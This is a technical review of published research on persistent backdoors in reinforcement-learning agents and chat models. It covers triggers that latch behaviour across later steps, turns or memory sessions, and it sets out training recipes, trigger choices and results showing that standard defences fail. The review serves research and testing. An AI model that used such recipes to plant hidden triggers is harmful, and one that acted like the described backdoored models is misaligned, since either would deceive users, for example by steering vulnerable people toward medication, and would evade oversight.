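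Wang and colleagues estimated that an LSTM's memory lasts hundreds of steps at most and decays gradually, so they chose a losing policy that loses quickly. The trigger lowered the agent's win rate by 17 to 37 percentage points, depending on the game. Most of the sampled games lasted only 60 to 70 steps, too short to show whether the switch would have lasted much longer. The training method is still useful for building a test model, because the program supplies a correct action at every step after the trigger, whereas the grid agent had to learn from one reward at the end.

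### A switch inside a world model

A more recent attack, *TrojanWorld* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), plants the backdoor in a different part of the agent, its world model. This network predicts what will happen after each possible action. A separate decision module, which the attack leaves unchanged, uses these predictions to choose what to do.

The experiments used three existing systems. In DreamerV3 and R2-Dreamer, the world model has a recurrent state, and a network called an actor turns that state directly into an action. TD-MPC2 works from a short window of recent observations and has no long-running state. It scores many candidate plans and carries out the first action of a good one. The tasks were simulated control problems, such as spinning an object with a finger or opening a drawer with a robot arm.

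The trigger was a magenta sphere that the agent could see but not bump into. It appeared halfway through the episode and stayed for 16 per cent of the episode's length. The triggered behaviour was a fixed action in which every control value is 0.5. Starting from a trained clean agent, Huang and colleagues continued to train the world model on its usual prediction task and added three objectives:

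- While the sphere is visible, the agent should choose the target action. With an actor, training reduces the difference between the actor's output and the target. With a planner, it raises the score of plans that begin with the target action above the scores of the strongest competitors.
- If the sphere has never appeared, the agent should act as the original clean agent would.
- For a few steps after the sphere disappears, the agent should still choose the target action. This covered eight steps for the two Dreamer systems and two steps for TD-MPC2.

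The third objective trains persistence directly. It uses the states the agent reaches from real observations after the sphere has gone, rather than states the model only predicts.

#### How long the behaviour lasted

Huang and colleagues measured error as the distance between the agent's action and the target action, averaged over the control values so that tasks of different sizes are comparable. They averaged this error separately over the period when the sphere was visible and an equally long period after its removal. The table shows the first average before each arrow and the second after it. Unmodified agents had errors between 0.775 and 1.165 in the later period.

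| Task collection | DreamerV3 | R2-Dreamer | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Control | 0.030 → 0.138 | 0.026 → 0.033 | 0.217 → 0.866 |
| MetaWorld | 0.277 → 0.251 | 0.306 → 0.250 | 0.423 → 0.702 |
| MyoSuite | 0.213 → 0.020 | 0.168 → 0.014 | not tested |
| RoboDesk | 0.322 → 0.305 | 0.319 → 0.379 | 0.094 → 0.981 |

The behaviour persisted in both recurrent systems but almost disappeared in TD-MPC2. When R2-Dreamer opened a drawer, the error after removal stayed at about 0.25 and the cosine similarity to the target was about 0.945. These values would result if three of the four control values were exactly right and the fourth was 1.0 instead of 0.5, so an error of this size doesn't necessarily mean that the switch is fading.

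The researchers also followed four DreamerV3 tasks to the end of the episode. The average cosine similarity after removal was 0.948 in the finger-spinning task and 1.000 in a key-turning task. The behaviour faded gradually in the other two, with averages of 0.732 and 0.704. In the finger-spinning task, the sphere was visible for 80 decisions and absent for the remaining 170 or so. Training had supervised only the first eight decisions after removal, so the switch lasted roughly twenty times longer than it was trained to.

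A likely reason the agent stays switched is that its recurrent state settles into a region where it keeps producing the target action, much as an LSTM cell can settle at a stable value. In the finger-spinning task, the error was 0.014 one step after the trigger was removed and 0.007 after sixteen steps, so the state was not drifting back. Huang and colleagues call this region a "decision basin" but warn that their two-dimensional plots do not establish a true attractor, meaning a set of states that the system returns to after small disturbances.

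The surroundings may also have helped keep the agent switched. An agent that repeats one action pushes its body or the object into an unusual position, and seeing that position could prompt the same action again. TD-MPC2 provides some evidence that this isn't the whole explanation, because its behaviour stopped even though it had performed similar actions. But TD-MPC2 also had only two supervised steps after the trigger was removed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the role of the recurrent state. TD-MPC2's score on the finger-spinning task fell by 99.8 per cent when the sphere stayed visible for the whole episode, compared with 17.9 per cent after a brief appearance, so it had learned the trigger well but didn't retain it after the sphere disappeared.

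Without the sphere, the backdoored agents kept at least 98.8 per cent of the clean agents' performance. The researchers counted false activations in only one task, finger spinning with DreamerV3, where no more than 0.05 per cent of untriggered decisions came close to the target action.

#### Attempts to remove it

Huang and colleagues adapted three defences to DreamerV3 and tested them on the finger-spinning task. Each defence could use clean data but had no access to the trigger or the target action. Fine-Pruning removes features that are inactive on clean inputs and then retrains the model on clean data. SHINE looks for features that seem to explain triggered decisions and retrains the agent to rely on them less. Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct the trigger and, in this version, then filters suspicious inputs.

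| Defence | Score without trigger | Error while sphere visible | Error after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 654.4 | 0.018 | 0.008 |
| Fine-Pruning, 5% removed | 645.5 | 0.025 | 0.395 |
| Fine-Pruning, 15% removed | 614.0 | 0.026 | 0.534 |
| SHINE | 438.4 | 0.018 | 0.006 |
| Neural Cleanse | 652.9 | 0.019 | 0.007 |

Neural Cleanse changed almost nothing. SHINE reduced the agent's normal score by a third and left the backdoor intact. Fine-Pruning greatly weakened persistence but barely changed the agent's response to the visible sphere, so recognising the trigger and holding the switched state may depend on partly different features. A test of a repaired model should check the two separately, since a model that no longer stays switched can still respond every time the trigger appears.

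These results come from one system on one task, and the whole study used ten episodes per condition. Huang and colleagues also note that they ran all their experiments in simulators, without the moving objects and lighting changes that a real camera would record, and that they did not try much larger world models.

### What the training episodes have to include

The clearest evidence on persistence comes from removing one TrojanWorld objective at a time. Without the objective for the steps after the trigger sphere disappeared, DreamerV3's error on those steps in finger spinning rose from 0.008 to 0.799, close to the unmodified agent's 0.927. Its error while the sphere was visible hardly changed. In the drawer task, the later error rose from 0.269 to 0.609, so some persistence remained there without direct training. Training on the later steps also taught the agent much of the earlier response.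 Removing only the objective for the visible period left the later error on finger spinning at 0.008 and raised the error while the sphere was visible to only 0.117.

A similar attack without such an objective produced no lasting switch. In *When the World Lies*, Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in world models by training them on what to do while the trigger is present. In a simulated arm-reaching task, the cosine similarity to the target action was 0.02 before the trigger, 0.88 during it and 0.06 afterwards. That agent was a planner, but a Dreamer-type agent they attacked also returned to normal once the trigger had gone. A recurrent state lets an agent stay switched, but the agent may not do so unless training requires it.

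How far the supervision should extend depends on the intended behaviour. In the grid world, the reward covered every step to the end of the episode. The job-scheduling agent's training covered both the switched period and the return to normal, and the agent learned to stop on time. TrojanWorld supervised only eight steps, so the behaviour lasted to the end in some tasks and faded in others. Training for a dependable latch should therefore include steps long after the trigger and, if there is an off-trigger, steps after that as well.

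The trigger should also appear at different times. If the orange patch always came at step 12, the agent could learn to look for it only then, and would get little practice at holding the bit for different lengths of time. The evidence that varying the time is necessary is mixed. TrojanWorld's standard set-up always introduced the sphere halfway through the episode, but on the drawer task, R2-Dreamer's error after the sphere's removal was almost the same when the sphere appeared at the start. The grid agent's poor result on the small 7×7 grid suggests that a very early trigger can still work poorly, even for an agent trained with random trigger times.

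The agent needs varied surroundings in training so that it learns to recognise the trigger in new places and to ignore things that merely resemble it. Moving TrojanWorld's sphere by two centimetres in the drawer task raised the error after removal from 0.250 to between 0.284 and 0.445, depending on the direction. The agent had apparently learned something about the sphere's position as well as its appearance.

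In *Backdoors in DRL*, Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues (2025) found a fairly simple remedy for the opposite problem. They trained agents with gated recurrent units, a simpler relative of the LSTM, in a coloured-wall maze like the one in the TrojAI report. The agent must pick the object that matches one in the starting room, and the trigger pattern makes it pick the other object. In some versions, the agent sees the pattern only in the starting room.

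At first, the agents often chose the wrong object when the trigger was absent, especially when the random wall colours happened to resemble it. Ashcraft and colleagues then added clean mazes whose patterns differed from the trigger in only a few squares. Of every ten mazes running in parallel, four were ordinary, four were near misses and two contained the trigger. This reduced the false activations, though the paper doesn't report by how much. The near misses show the agent exactly where the trigger ends and harmless patterns begin, which random variation can't do efficiently.

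Even with this mix, training did not always work. Of 360 backdoored maze agents, 67 per cent reached a 95 per cent success rate on triggered mazes, and 86 per cent did so on clean ones. Only half of the 180 agents trained without a backdoor reached that rate on clean mazes, so the ordinary memory task was already difficult. Training took hundreds of millions of observations, and Ashcraft and colleagues selected agents with perfect scores to examine in detail. Someone building a test model this way will probably need to train several and discard some.

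## Training a language model whose behaviour depends on earlier turns

Recurrent agents stayed switched most reliably when their training covered the steps after the trigger. In a chat model, those steps are the later replies. The builder of a harmless test model would normally fine-tune an existing chat model on example conversations, although the model that Kulumba and colleagues studied acquired its Latin trigger during pretraining. For each reply in an example, the model gives every token a probability, and training reduces

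loss = −Σ log p(token | all earlier text)

where the sum runs over the tokens of the assistant's replies. If every example reply after the Latin phrase is French, the loss is high whenever the model expects English there.

A single training conversation can fit several rules. Suppose the trigger phrase appears in the second message and all later replies are in French. The model could learn to reply in French once it has seen the phrase, to reply in French from the second turn onwards, or to continue in the language of the previous reply. Only other conversations in the training set can rule out the wrong rules.

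### Four kinds of conversation

A latch with an on-trigger and an off-trigger needs at least four kinds of training conversation. In the table, each trigger is a different Latin phrase that the user types.

| Conversation | Replies | What it teaches | Likely fault without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | English throughout | English is the default | French with no trigger at all |
| One on-trigger, at varied turns | English before it, French from then on | The switch holds | French for one reply only, or French tied to a turn number |
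| On-trigger, then off-trigger | English, French, English again | The reset | French until the conversation ends |
| Near-miss | English throughout | Where the trigger's boundary lies | French after text that resembles the trigger |

An experiment in *Turn-Based Structural Triggers* shows how much a backdoor's timing depends on training with normal replies. The paper's backdoored models are meant to behave normally for eight turns and give one fixed reply from the ninth turn onwards. When the researchers dropped a penalty for predicting the fixed reply too early, one model still behaved correctly on 97.44 per cent of the early turns. When they also dropped the training on normal replies, the figure fell to 5.61 per cent, because the model had learned the fixed reply but almost nothing about when to give it.

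The on-trigger has to come at different turns because models can learn to count turns, as the same paper demonstrates. But spreading it evenly across turns gives the model the least training on the longest gaps between trigger and reply, which are probably the hardest. For example, ten conversations of ten turns each, with the on-trigger at turn one in the first, turn two in the second and so on, contain ten French replies in the same turn as the trigger, five that come five turns later, and only one that comes nine turns later. Longer conversations and extra examples with an early trigger would correct this.

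The training conversations should also use the off-trigger in more than one pattern. If it always appears exactly once, after the on-trigger, the model can learn to speak English whenever the off-trigger is anywhere in the context, and it would then ignore a second on-trigger. Some conversations should therefore switch the latch on, off and on again, and some should contain an off-trigger while the latch is already at 0.

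A model may not learn the order of two triggers unless the training data require it. Tong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Triggers*, trained models to give a backdoor response once two triggers had appeared in a conversation. When they reversed the order of the triggers in testing, a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters still gave that response in 70 to almost 100 per cent of cases. This did not harm their design, but it would be a problem for a latch, which depends on the order.

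Ordinary chat models show that training can produce such a switch. Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, can write out its reasoning before it answers, and users can turn this on or off by typing one of two short flags. According to NVIDIA's documentation page for one of these models, *Qwen3 8B Instruct*, the model follows the most recent flag in a conversation with several turns, which is the latch rule with a visible and documented trigger. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a design in which the user can append the flag to every message, so it can work without memory of earlier turns. It also reports that explicit flags changed the mode more reliably than a change in the chat template, the formatting that the software puts around each message.

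Near-misses for the language switch could include half of the Latin phrase, a different Latin sentence or the phrase in English translation. Tong and colleagues similarly supplemented the conversations containing both triggers with a matching share containing only one trigger and a normal reply. The Mistral models then responded to a single trigger in at most 11 per cent of tests, but Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters did so in up to 60 per cent. Adding near-misses therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will be free of false activations, and a builder has to measure these on near-misses left out of training.

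### Separating the trigger from the French it produces

If the on-trigger appears at turn two, the French reply at turn eight follows six other French replies. The model can predict the language of the eighth reply from the seventh alone, so the loss does little to train it to use the trigger. The switch would then depend on the model's own earlier replies, and one request for an English answer could end it.

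Adding two kinds of conversation to the training data would work against this shortcut. In the first, the user asks for a single answer in French without typing the trigger, and the reply after that answer is in English. In the second, the trigger appears early, but every reply after it is in English except the last, which is in French. Training on those English replies would teach the model to answer in English after the trigger, so the builder keeps them in the context but excludes them from the loss.

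*Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta's developers trained a chat model to keep following an ordinary instruction given at the start of a conversation. Their early models stopped following such instructions within a few turns. The developers added an instruction, such as "speak in French", to every user message in existing dialogues and had the model write a reply. They then deleted the instruction from every message except the first. In training, they set the loss to zero on everything before the last turn, because the earlier replies didn't match the instruction.

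To test the result, human evaluators gave the model a persona or a hobby in the first message and asked about it later:

| Turn | Correct before this training | Correct after it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 10% | 100% |
| 6 | 0% | 100% |
| 20 | 0% | 100% |

The trained model also kept following instructions that were not in the training data, such as always answering in haiku. Attention plots showed large weights on the original instruction for more of the dialogue, which suggests that the model was retrieving the instruction again.

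This test was easier than keeping a backdoor switched on across turns. The evaluators asked directly about the stored fact, whereas a language switch has to affect answers to unrelated questions. An instruction to speak French also describes the behaviour, whereas the model has to learn in training what a Latin trigger phrase should make it do. The test had no equivalent of an off-trigger either. The team suggested adding dialogues in which the instruction changes partway through, but left that for later work.

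### Triggers spread over several turns

Most published backdoors for conversations make the trigger more complicated rather than making the effect last longer. *Exploring Backdoor Vulnerabilities of Chat Models* (2024) spread several kinds of request over different turns and trained the model to give a harmful reply only after all of them had come up. Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, did so in over 90 per cent of tests. The rate stayed above 60 per cent after further safety training, which is evidence that the backdoor survives training, but not that its effect lasts into later turns.

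Tong and colleagues put one trigger in each of the first two user messages and replaced the second reply with a fixed refusal. As triggers, they tried rare letter strings, personal names in front of the message, and strings chosen by a search algorithm. The next table gives the share of tests in which the Mistral model refused after training on data where 10 per cent of conversations contained both triggers.

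| Type of trigger | As trained | Order swapped | Second trigger one turn later | First trigger twice, no second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare strings | 96.4% | 85.5% | 64.9% | 21.0% |
| Names | 95.7% | 96.9% | 60.3% | 0.3% |
| Searched strings | 99.7% | 99.6% | 11.8% | 73.9% |

One extra turn between the triggers weakened all three versions. Tong and colleagues attribute this to the model losing earlier context. But every poisoned training conversation had its triggers in the first two messages, so the unfamiliar position could explain the drop equally well. Either way, a latch trained with the trigger in one place may be less reliable when the trigger appears elsewhere.

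The last column also shows that, with searched strings, the model often responded to two copies of the same trigger, as if it had partly learned to count odd-looking strings, but it almost never did so with names. Two recognisably different phrases are therefore probably a safer pair of on- and off-triggers than two gibberish strings, though these figures come from only one base model.

Both of these 2024 backdoors use a trigger spread over more than one turn, so the model has to retain information about the first part until the last part arrives. But the success rates measure only the first reply after the trigger is complete, so they do not show whether the behaviour would continue in later turns.

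### Activation by turn number

*Turn-Based Structural Triggers*, first released in January 2026, describes a backdoor created by fine-tuning four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on conversations of 2 to 15 turns. On average, the models gave a fixed reply on 98.10 per cent of turns from the ninth onwards and avoided it on 99.96 per cent of earlier turns. On two collections of dialogues from other sources, these averages were 91.73 and 98.95 per cent.

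Conversations with more turns also contain more text, so the researchers checked whether one model was responding to length instead of the number of turns. At turn nine it gave the fixed reply in about 97 to 99 per cent of tests, whether the conversation contained 1,800 tokens or 3,900. At turn eight, with 3,800 tokens, it behaved normally in 99.84 per cent of tests. It seems to have counted turns from the formatting around messages. The success rate fell below 5 per cent when the researchers rewrote the conversations in an unfamiliar format, with the same words in the same order.

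A backdoor triggered by the turn number does not test persistence after a single trigger, because the model can compute the turn number from the current context each time. The researchers also built a version that requires both the ninth turn and a short key. The key must be in the current message, so this version does not depend on remembering an earlier trigger either.

### A trigger in the model's own answer

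In *The Model Plants the Trigger* (October 2026), Zhang, Guan and colleagues moved the trigger, the word "dormant", from the user's messages to the model's. If the model happened to write "dormant" in its first answer, it complied in the second turn with a harmful request that it would otherwise have refused.

The training set had 1,000 conversations and used matched pairs with the same user messages. In each pair, only one conversation had the trigger word in the first answer, and only that one ended in compliance. The experiments covered four open models and three proportions of poisoned data. When the word was in the first answer, the models complied in 84 to 100 per cent of tests. When they answered a similar first question without using the word, they refused in 83 to 100 per cent. As few as 50 triggered examples were enough for rates in these ranges.

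For a language switch, matched pairs would use the same questions with and without the Latin phrase, so that the topic doesn't predict the language. The builder also has to decide whether the phrase should set the latch when it appears in the model's own reply, since a user may ask what the phrase means and the model may quote it in its answer. If only users should be able to set the latch, the training data need conversations in which the phrase appears in a reply and the language stays English.

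An ordinary word is a riskier trigger for a latch than for most backdoors. Zhang and colleagues counted how often "dormant" appears in three collections of conversations. In WildChat, a collection of real chats, it was in 0.19 per cent of rounds, where a round is one user message and its reply. If rounds were independent, the chance of meeting it at least once in 40 rounds would be

1 − (1 − 0.00193)⁴⁰ ≈ 7.4 per cent

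Accidentally triggering an ordinary backdoor affects a single reply, but with a latch it changes the model's behaviour for the rest of the conversation. A trigger word as rare as "petrichor" would reduce the chance of this to about 0.2 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues tested only two-turn conversations and name longer gaps as an open question. Their models carry information from one turn to the next, but the experiment doesn't show a switch that stays on. The design could produce one if each French reply contained a word that made the next reply French, much like the written reminders Liu and colleagues describe.

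### Lapses within a reply

A switch can also fail before the first reply is finished. In *DualEdit*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied backdoors planted by directly changing a few weights so that a model complies with harmful requests. They found that a triggered model often began by agreeing and then returned to a refusal in the same reply, which they call "safety fallback". With earlier editing methods, refusal words often became more likely again between about the tenth and the twenty-seventh token. The equivalent failure in the language example would be a reply that begins with a French sentence and continues in English.

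Jiang and colleagues report fallback rates between 31 and 68 per cent for four earlier methods, tested on three models and three sets of prompts. These rates may overstate the problem, because the measure seems to include some plain refusals. It should by definition count only replies that start by agreeing, yet the unedited models, which mostly refuse, score between 75 and 96 per cent. The rise in refusal words partway through a reply is better evidence of fallback.

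The earlier methods mainly targeted the opening words of the reply. Fine-tuning on complete French replies covers every token, so it should make lapses later in the reply less common, but someone who checks only the first sentence would still miss them. The finding concerns lapses within one reply and doesn't show whether a switch would last into the next.

### The one direct test

As of December 2026, there appears to be only one study that triggers a backdoor in a language model and then follows the behaviour over later turns, *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems* (Xia, Shang and Zhang, November 2026). They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, each on two Chinese collections of counselling dialogues, PsyDT and PsyDial.

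The trigger was a phrase meaning "extremely desperate" in the user's message. Once it appeared, the model was meant to steer the user towards medication for the rest of the conversation. Each poisoned training dialogue contained 15 counsellor replies that did this, and the simulated users reacted in varied ways, some with hesitation or resistance. As in TrojanWorld, the model was trained directly on the turns after the trigger.

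In testing, the model and a simulated user continued each triggered conversation for 15 more replies. Xia and colleagues tested 20 settings, which combined two models, two collections (PsyDT and PsyDial) and five amounts of poisoned data. They ran 134 conversations in each PsyDT setting and 67 in each PsyDial setting, for a total of 30,150 replies.

With 500 poisoned dialogues, 75 to 93 per cent of the replies met the criterion for steering. But the criterion also covered suggestions of professional assessment or therapy, which a normal counselling model might well make to a desperate user. Xia and colleagues therefore gave the clean model the same conversation history at every step and scored its reply too.

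| Collection and model | Backdoored | Clean, same history | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PsyDT, Llama 3 | 87.06% | 59.65% | 27.41 |
| PsyDT, Qwen2 | 75.07% | 67.26% | 7.81 |
| PsyDial, Llama 3 | 92.94% | 43.38% | 49.55 |
| PsyDial, Qwen2 | 77.21% | 58.31% | 18.91 |

The backdoored model steered more often in all 20 settings, including with users simulated to resist suggestions. With only 100 poisoned dialogues, however, the difference ranged from 0.50 to 19.30 points. The comparison is less exact for PsyDT, because GPT-4o labelled the backdoored replies and the smaller GPT-4o-mini labelled the clean ones. For PsyDial, GPT-4o-mini labelled both.

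The difference shrank as conversations went on in 19 of the 20 settings. For Llama 3 on PsyDT, it fell from 56.22 points over the first three replies to 4.78 over the last five. For Llama 3 on PsyDial, it fell from 70.15 to 21.19, and for Qwen2 on PsyDT from 40.30 to −5.97.

The backdoored models kept steering. In 17 of the 20 settings, their steering rate was higher in the last five replies than in the first three. The clean model's rate rose in all 20, as it also continued with treatment once that had become the subject of the conversation. The clean model had never learned the trigger and could only be following the history, so this is direct evidence that the model's own output acts as a carrier.

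This result does not show whether the backdoored model was still in a switched state at the end. The state may have faded while the conversation kept the behaviour going. It may also have been intact but hard to detect, because a clean rate of 90 per cent would leave room for a difference of only 10 points. To distinguish these cases, an experimenter could keep the trigger but replace the later replies with neutral ones, or keep the replies and delete the trigger.

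Xia and colleagues also tried a maths tutoring task. The trigger appeared once, in the student's first message, and was meant to make the tutor support a wrong solution. Training used 60 poisoned dialogues and 2,262 clean ones. Over five open-ended turns on 76 problems, 59.21 per cent of the tutor's replies supported the error. A separately trained model that had to support the error only in its first reply did so on 98.68 per cent of problems.

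A language switch is easier to measure than either task, but it would still need a clean model with the same history as a control, since a clean model that reads ten replies in French may well write the next one in French too. The study by Xia and colleagues has no off-trigger, and its longest test ends 15 replies after activation.

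## Switches whose state is kept outside the model

A deployed language model stores nothing between requests. Its weights are fixed, and its reply depends only on those weights, the text it receives and some randomness in choosing tokens. If a model consistently answers a question in English on Monday and in French on Tuesday, and chance can't explain the difference, then either the text it received on Tuesday was different or a program around it altered its input or output.

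In four designs published in 2026, the model behaves as if it had been switched, but the record of the switch is stored in text or in a running program. Anyone judging these designs as evidence has to separate what training put into the weights from what ordinary code did.

### Text that the model reads again

Salem, Paverd and Abdelnabi (2026), in *Position: Stateless Yet Not Forgetful*, use the term "implicit memory" for a model's ability to carry state between separate conversations in its own outputs. For example, a user asks a coding assistant for a program, and days later pastes the code into a new conversation to have it changed. If the code contains a mark that the model can recognise, pasting it also carries the state into the new conversation. The same mark could reach a different user or a different model.

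This channel can add information but can't reliably remove it. Suppose a mark in a document means "reply in French". Draft 1 comes from before the on-trigger and has no mark. Draft 2 comes from after it and has one. Draft 3 comes from after an off-trigger, so the model has left the mark out. When a user later pastes in an unmarked draft, the model can't tell whether someone switched French off or had not yet switched it on. Salem and colleagues therefore treat implicit memory as append-only, with the update rule

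new state = carried state OR conditions met by the current input

For a single bit, this is a latch with an on-trigger and no off-trigger. The latch can still turn off, because a user who goes back to draft 1 also restores the state that draft held. For the same reason, a count kept this way is only a lower bound on the number of events.

Salem and colleagues used the rule to build what they call a "time bomb", a backdoor that activates only after several conditions have occurred over a series of interactions. It tracks eight conditions with one bit each and activates when all eight bits are 1. They built it in two ways. For eight existing model configurations, they explained the rule in a hidden system prompt (instructions placed before the user's message) and left the weights unchanged. They also fine-tuned six open models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the range of results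 in each group. "Reasoning" means that the model works through intermediate steps before it answers.

| Test | Prompted, no reasoning | Prompted, reasoning | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight bits correct, no earlier state | 12.9–26.4% | 56.2–65.8% | 77.8–82.4% |
| All eight bits correct, earlier state in the input | 26.7–31.2% | 52.3–81.1% | 88.6–90.8% |
| Activates when all bits are 1 | 75.4–100% | 79.0–99.7% | 90.1–98.4% |
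| Activates when some bit is 0 | 13.2–29.4% | 0.0–2.3% | 1.3–1.9% |

Even the smallest fine-tuned model updated the bits more accurately than the best prompted one. But the experimenters tested only single steps, attaching a random earlier state to each input instead of passing a model's real outputs through a chain of conversations. The fine-tuned models got about 98 per cent of individual bits right when there was an earlier state to carry forward. If errors were independent, a bit would have only an even chance of surviving 34 steps. A bit set by mistake would stay at 1, while a lost bit would return only if its condition recurred or someone pasted in an older marked text.

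Fine-tuning taught these models to read a state, update it and act on it, but users carried the state between interactions. The result is therefore good evidence that a small model can learn the update rule of a latch, but not that it can hold the bit internally. The prompted versions involved no training. Salem and colleagues also discuss whether future models might start to record state for themselves in this way without being trained to, but they do not claim that present models do.

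### A memory store that the agent writes to

The memory store that Dai and colleagues gave their agent is a more dependable carrier, because every new session starts with its current contents. Their main program carries out a task in two steps. Each step needs a different kind of tool, and no session offers both, so the agent has to remember how far it has got. Leaving aside what the steps do, the Mealy machine has these transitions:

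| Stored state | Condition in this session | What the agent does | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | trigger appears | writes the trigger and a state to memory | waiting for step 1 |
| waiting for step 1 | first tool missing | nothing | waiting for step 1 |
| waiting for step 1 | first tool available | does step 1 and saves the result | waiting for step 2 |
| waiting for step 2 | second tool missing | nothing | waiting for step 2 |
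| waiting for step 2 | second tool available | does step 2 | finished |

Dai and colleagues trained each row as a separate small backdoor, triggered by the stored state combined with the condition. The training set had 800 examples of transitions and 200 of ordinary work. Each example covered one session and started with the correct state already in memory, so the model never saw a complete run in training. In testing, each session started with whatever the agent had written in the previous one.

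Each test run had five sessions, one for each row of the table. The researchers did three rounds of 100 triggered and 100 untriggered runs on each of four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The next table has a column for each session, showing the share of triggered runs in which every step was correct up to the end of that session. The last of these columns therefore gives the share of triggered runs that were correct throughout. The two columns on the right give false activations in the untriggered runs.

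| Model | 1: start | 2: wait | 3: step 1 | 4: wait | 5: step 2 | Any program action, no trigger | Final step, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 100% | 84.7% | 84.7% | 82.7% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.0% | 92.3% | 86.0% | 85.0% | 71.7% | 6.0% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 100% | 88.7% | 88.7% | 88.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 100% | 100% | 97.7% | 96.7% | 94.7% | 7.3% | 0.3% |

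No model lost more than 2.7 points in a waiting session, and most of the failures came in sessions where the agent had to act and record something new. This is expected when an external store holds the state, because the agent only has to leave the entry unchanged, whereas a recurrent network has to preserve its bit at every token.

Complete runs were also less common than the success rates of the single steps would suggest. When Dai and colleagues tested each transition separately, starting from a correct state, Llama succeeded in 96 per cent of cases at step 1 and in all cases at the other steps. Multiplying these rates gives an expected 96 per cent of runs completed, but the observed figure was 82.7 per cent. Part of the gap may come from how tokens were selected, since the separate tests always took the most probable token and the full runs included some randomness. The rest may come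 from entries that the agent wrote slightly differently from its training examples.

Unlike implicit memory, this store can go back to an earlier state, because the agent can overwrite an entry and the next session receives the current version. In a seven-session test program, the agent saved a record in one session, checked in a later one whether it was still up to date, and if not, deleted it and returned to the previous state. The models completed 26 to 91 per cent of runs. The return step lowered Llama's success rate by 13 points and the other models' rates by at most one. The weakest model, Qwen2.5-7B, had already failed in 53 per cent of runs by the end of the first session, so the return was not its main problem. The program that only adds to its three bits succeeded in 97 to 100 per cent of runs, whatever order the conditions arrived in. Dai and colleagues point out that this program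 was also easier because all the necessary tools were always available.

The models did not generalize to transitions missing from their training data. When the researchers replaced the training examples for one transition with ordinary ones, that transition failed in every test on all four models, while the other transitions mostly still worked.

The main program also ran in OpenClaw, an existing agent system that keeps its memory in a plain text file. Two Qwen models each completed 85 per cent of runs. In untriggered runs, one model took some program action 10 per cent of the time and the other 3 per cent.

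In these cases, training taught the model to switch states and write the state down. Ordinary software stored that text and put it back into the prompt, which Dai and colleagues name as a requirement of the attack. In every session, the model therefore acts as an ordinary backdoored model with the trigger in its prompt. The high retention rates show that a model can learn to use an external latch, but they don't measure how long it could hold a state of its own.

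An agent's memory can also change its later behaviour even if the model has no backdoor. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested six unmodified models with documents written to make an assistant store a false memory about its user, such as a preference the user had never expressed. For goals that concerned conversation, and with each model managing its own memory, the false entry was stored in 64.2 to 99.8 per cent of tests. A separate memory manager later retrieved it for 90 to 95 per cent of related questions but only 3 to 8 per cent of unrelated ones. When the entry was in context, it influenced 42 to 85 per cent of related conversations. This can look like a latch, since one exposure affects many later sessions, but the models were only using the false preference as they would use a true one. Dai's stored state, by contrast, affects only a model trained to act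 on it.

### Code that counts triggers

In the two remaining designs, a program keeps the state and also decides when it should change. Ding, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Delayed Backdoor Attacks*, added a small counting module to BERT, an older language model used here to sort texts into classes. The module counts inputs that contain exactly two of four rare letter strings. Until the count reaches a threshold, it hides those strings from the model's attention, so that the classifier treats the text normally. After that, whenever an input contains the trigger, the module changes the classifier's scores:

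- it adds ε to the score of the chosen class
- it subtracts ε/(C − 1) from the score of every other class, where C is the number of classes

Ding and colleagues set ε to 100, while the classifier's own scores usually lie between −10 and 10. With two classes, the module shifts the difference between the scores by 200, whereas the classifier alone would rarely produce a difference of more than 20. The bias therefore decides the outcome regardless of what the weights have learned.

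The threshold was 500 triggered inputs. In a test with 700 of them, almost none of the first 400 produced the chosen class, a few did between 400 and 500, and nearly all did after that. Success after the threshold was 98.7 to 100 per cent on four datasets, and accuracy on ordinary texts stayed within about one point of a clean classifier's. The formula in the paper does not give this threshold, however. It puts the switch at

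⌈(a/c)^(1/b) − 1⌉

triggered inputs, and with the values in the paper's sensitivity tests, a = 250,000, b = 2 and c = 500, this comes to 22. A value of c = 1 would give 499, so the code probably used something other than the printed settings.

The count covers all inputs since the program loaded the model, so one user's triggers bring the switch closer for everyone else. Closing a conversation does not affect the count, but reloading the model resets it to zero.

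*Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (Imu, Nahid and colleagues, October 2026) describes a staged attack that uses a similar counter with a larger model. A program called a stage controller sits between the user and the model and counts how many of eight ordinary words have appeared. One or two words mean stage 1, three or four mean stage 2, and so on up to stage 4. When a request contains a trigger word, the controller adds a special token for the current stage to the front of the request. The user does not see this token.

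The model learned only what to do for each token. Stage 1 calls for a normal, correct answer, stage 2 for reasoning with a missing step, stage 3 for wrong reasoning that still ends in the right answer, and stage 4 for wrong reasoning and a wrong answer. Imu and colleagues used 1,800 training examples for each task, 600 of them ordinary and 300 for each stage, and spread the trigger words evenly over the stages so that no word would indicate the stage. The table shows how often the answers matched the intended stage, averaged over three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

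| Task | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank (reasoning in ordinary language) | 91.1% | 75.6% | 77.8% | 96.7% |
| PrOntoQA (formal logic) | 99.5% | 95.2% | 93.3% | 99.1% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 85.6% | 95.6% | 93.3% | 92.2% |

They also checked the moments when the controller moved to a new stage, counting a success only if the last answer before the change and the first one after it both matched. The success rate was 90.4 per cent on PrOntoQA, 85.9 per cent on GSM8K and 66.7 per cent on EntailmentBank. Changing the order of the trigger words made little difference, as expected, because the controller only counts them.

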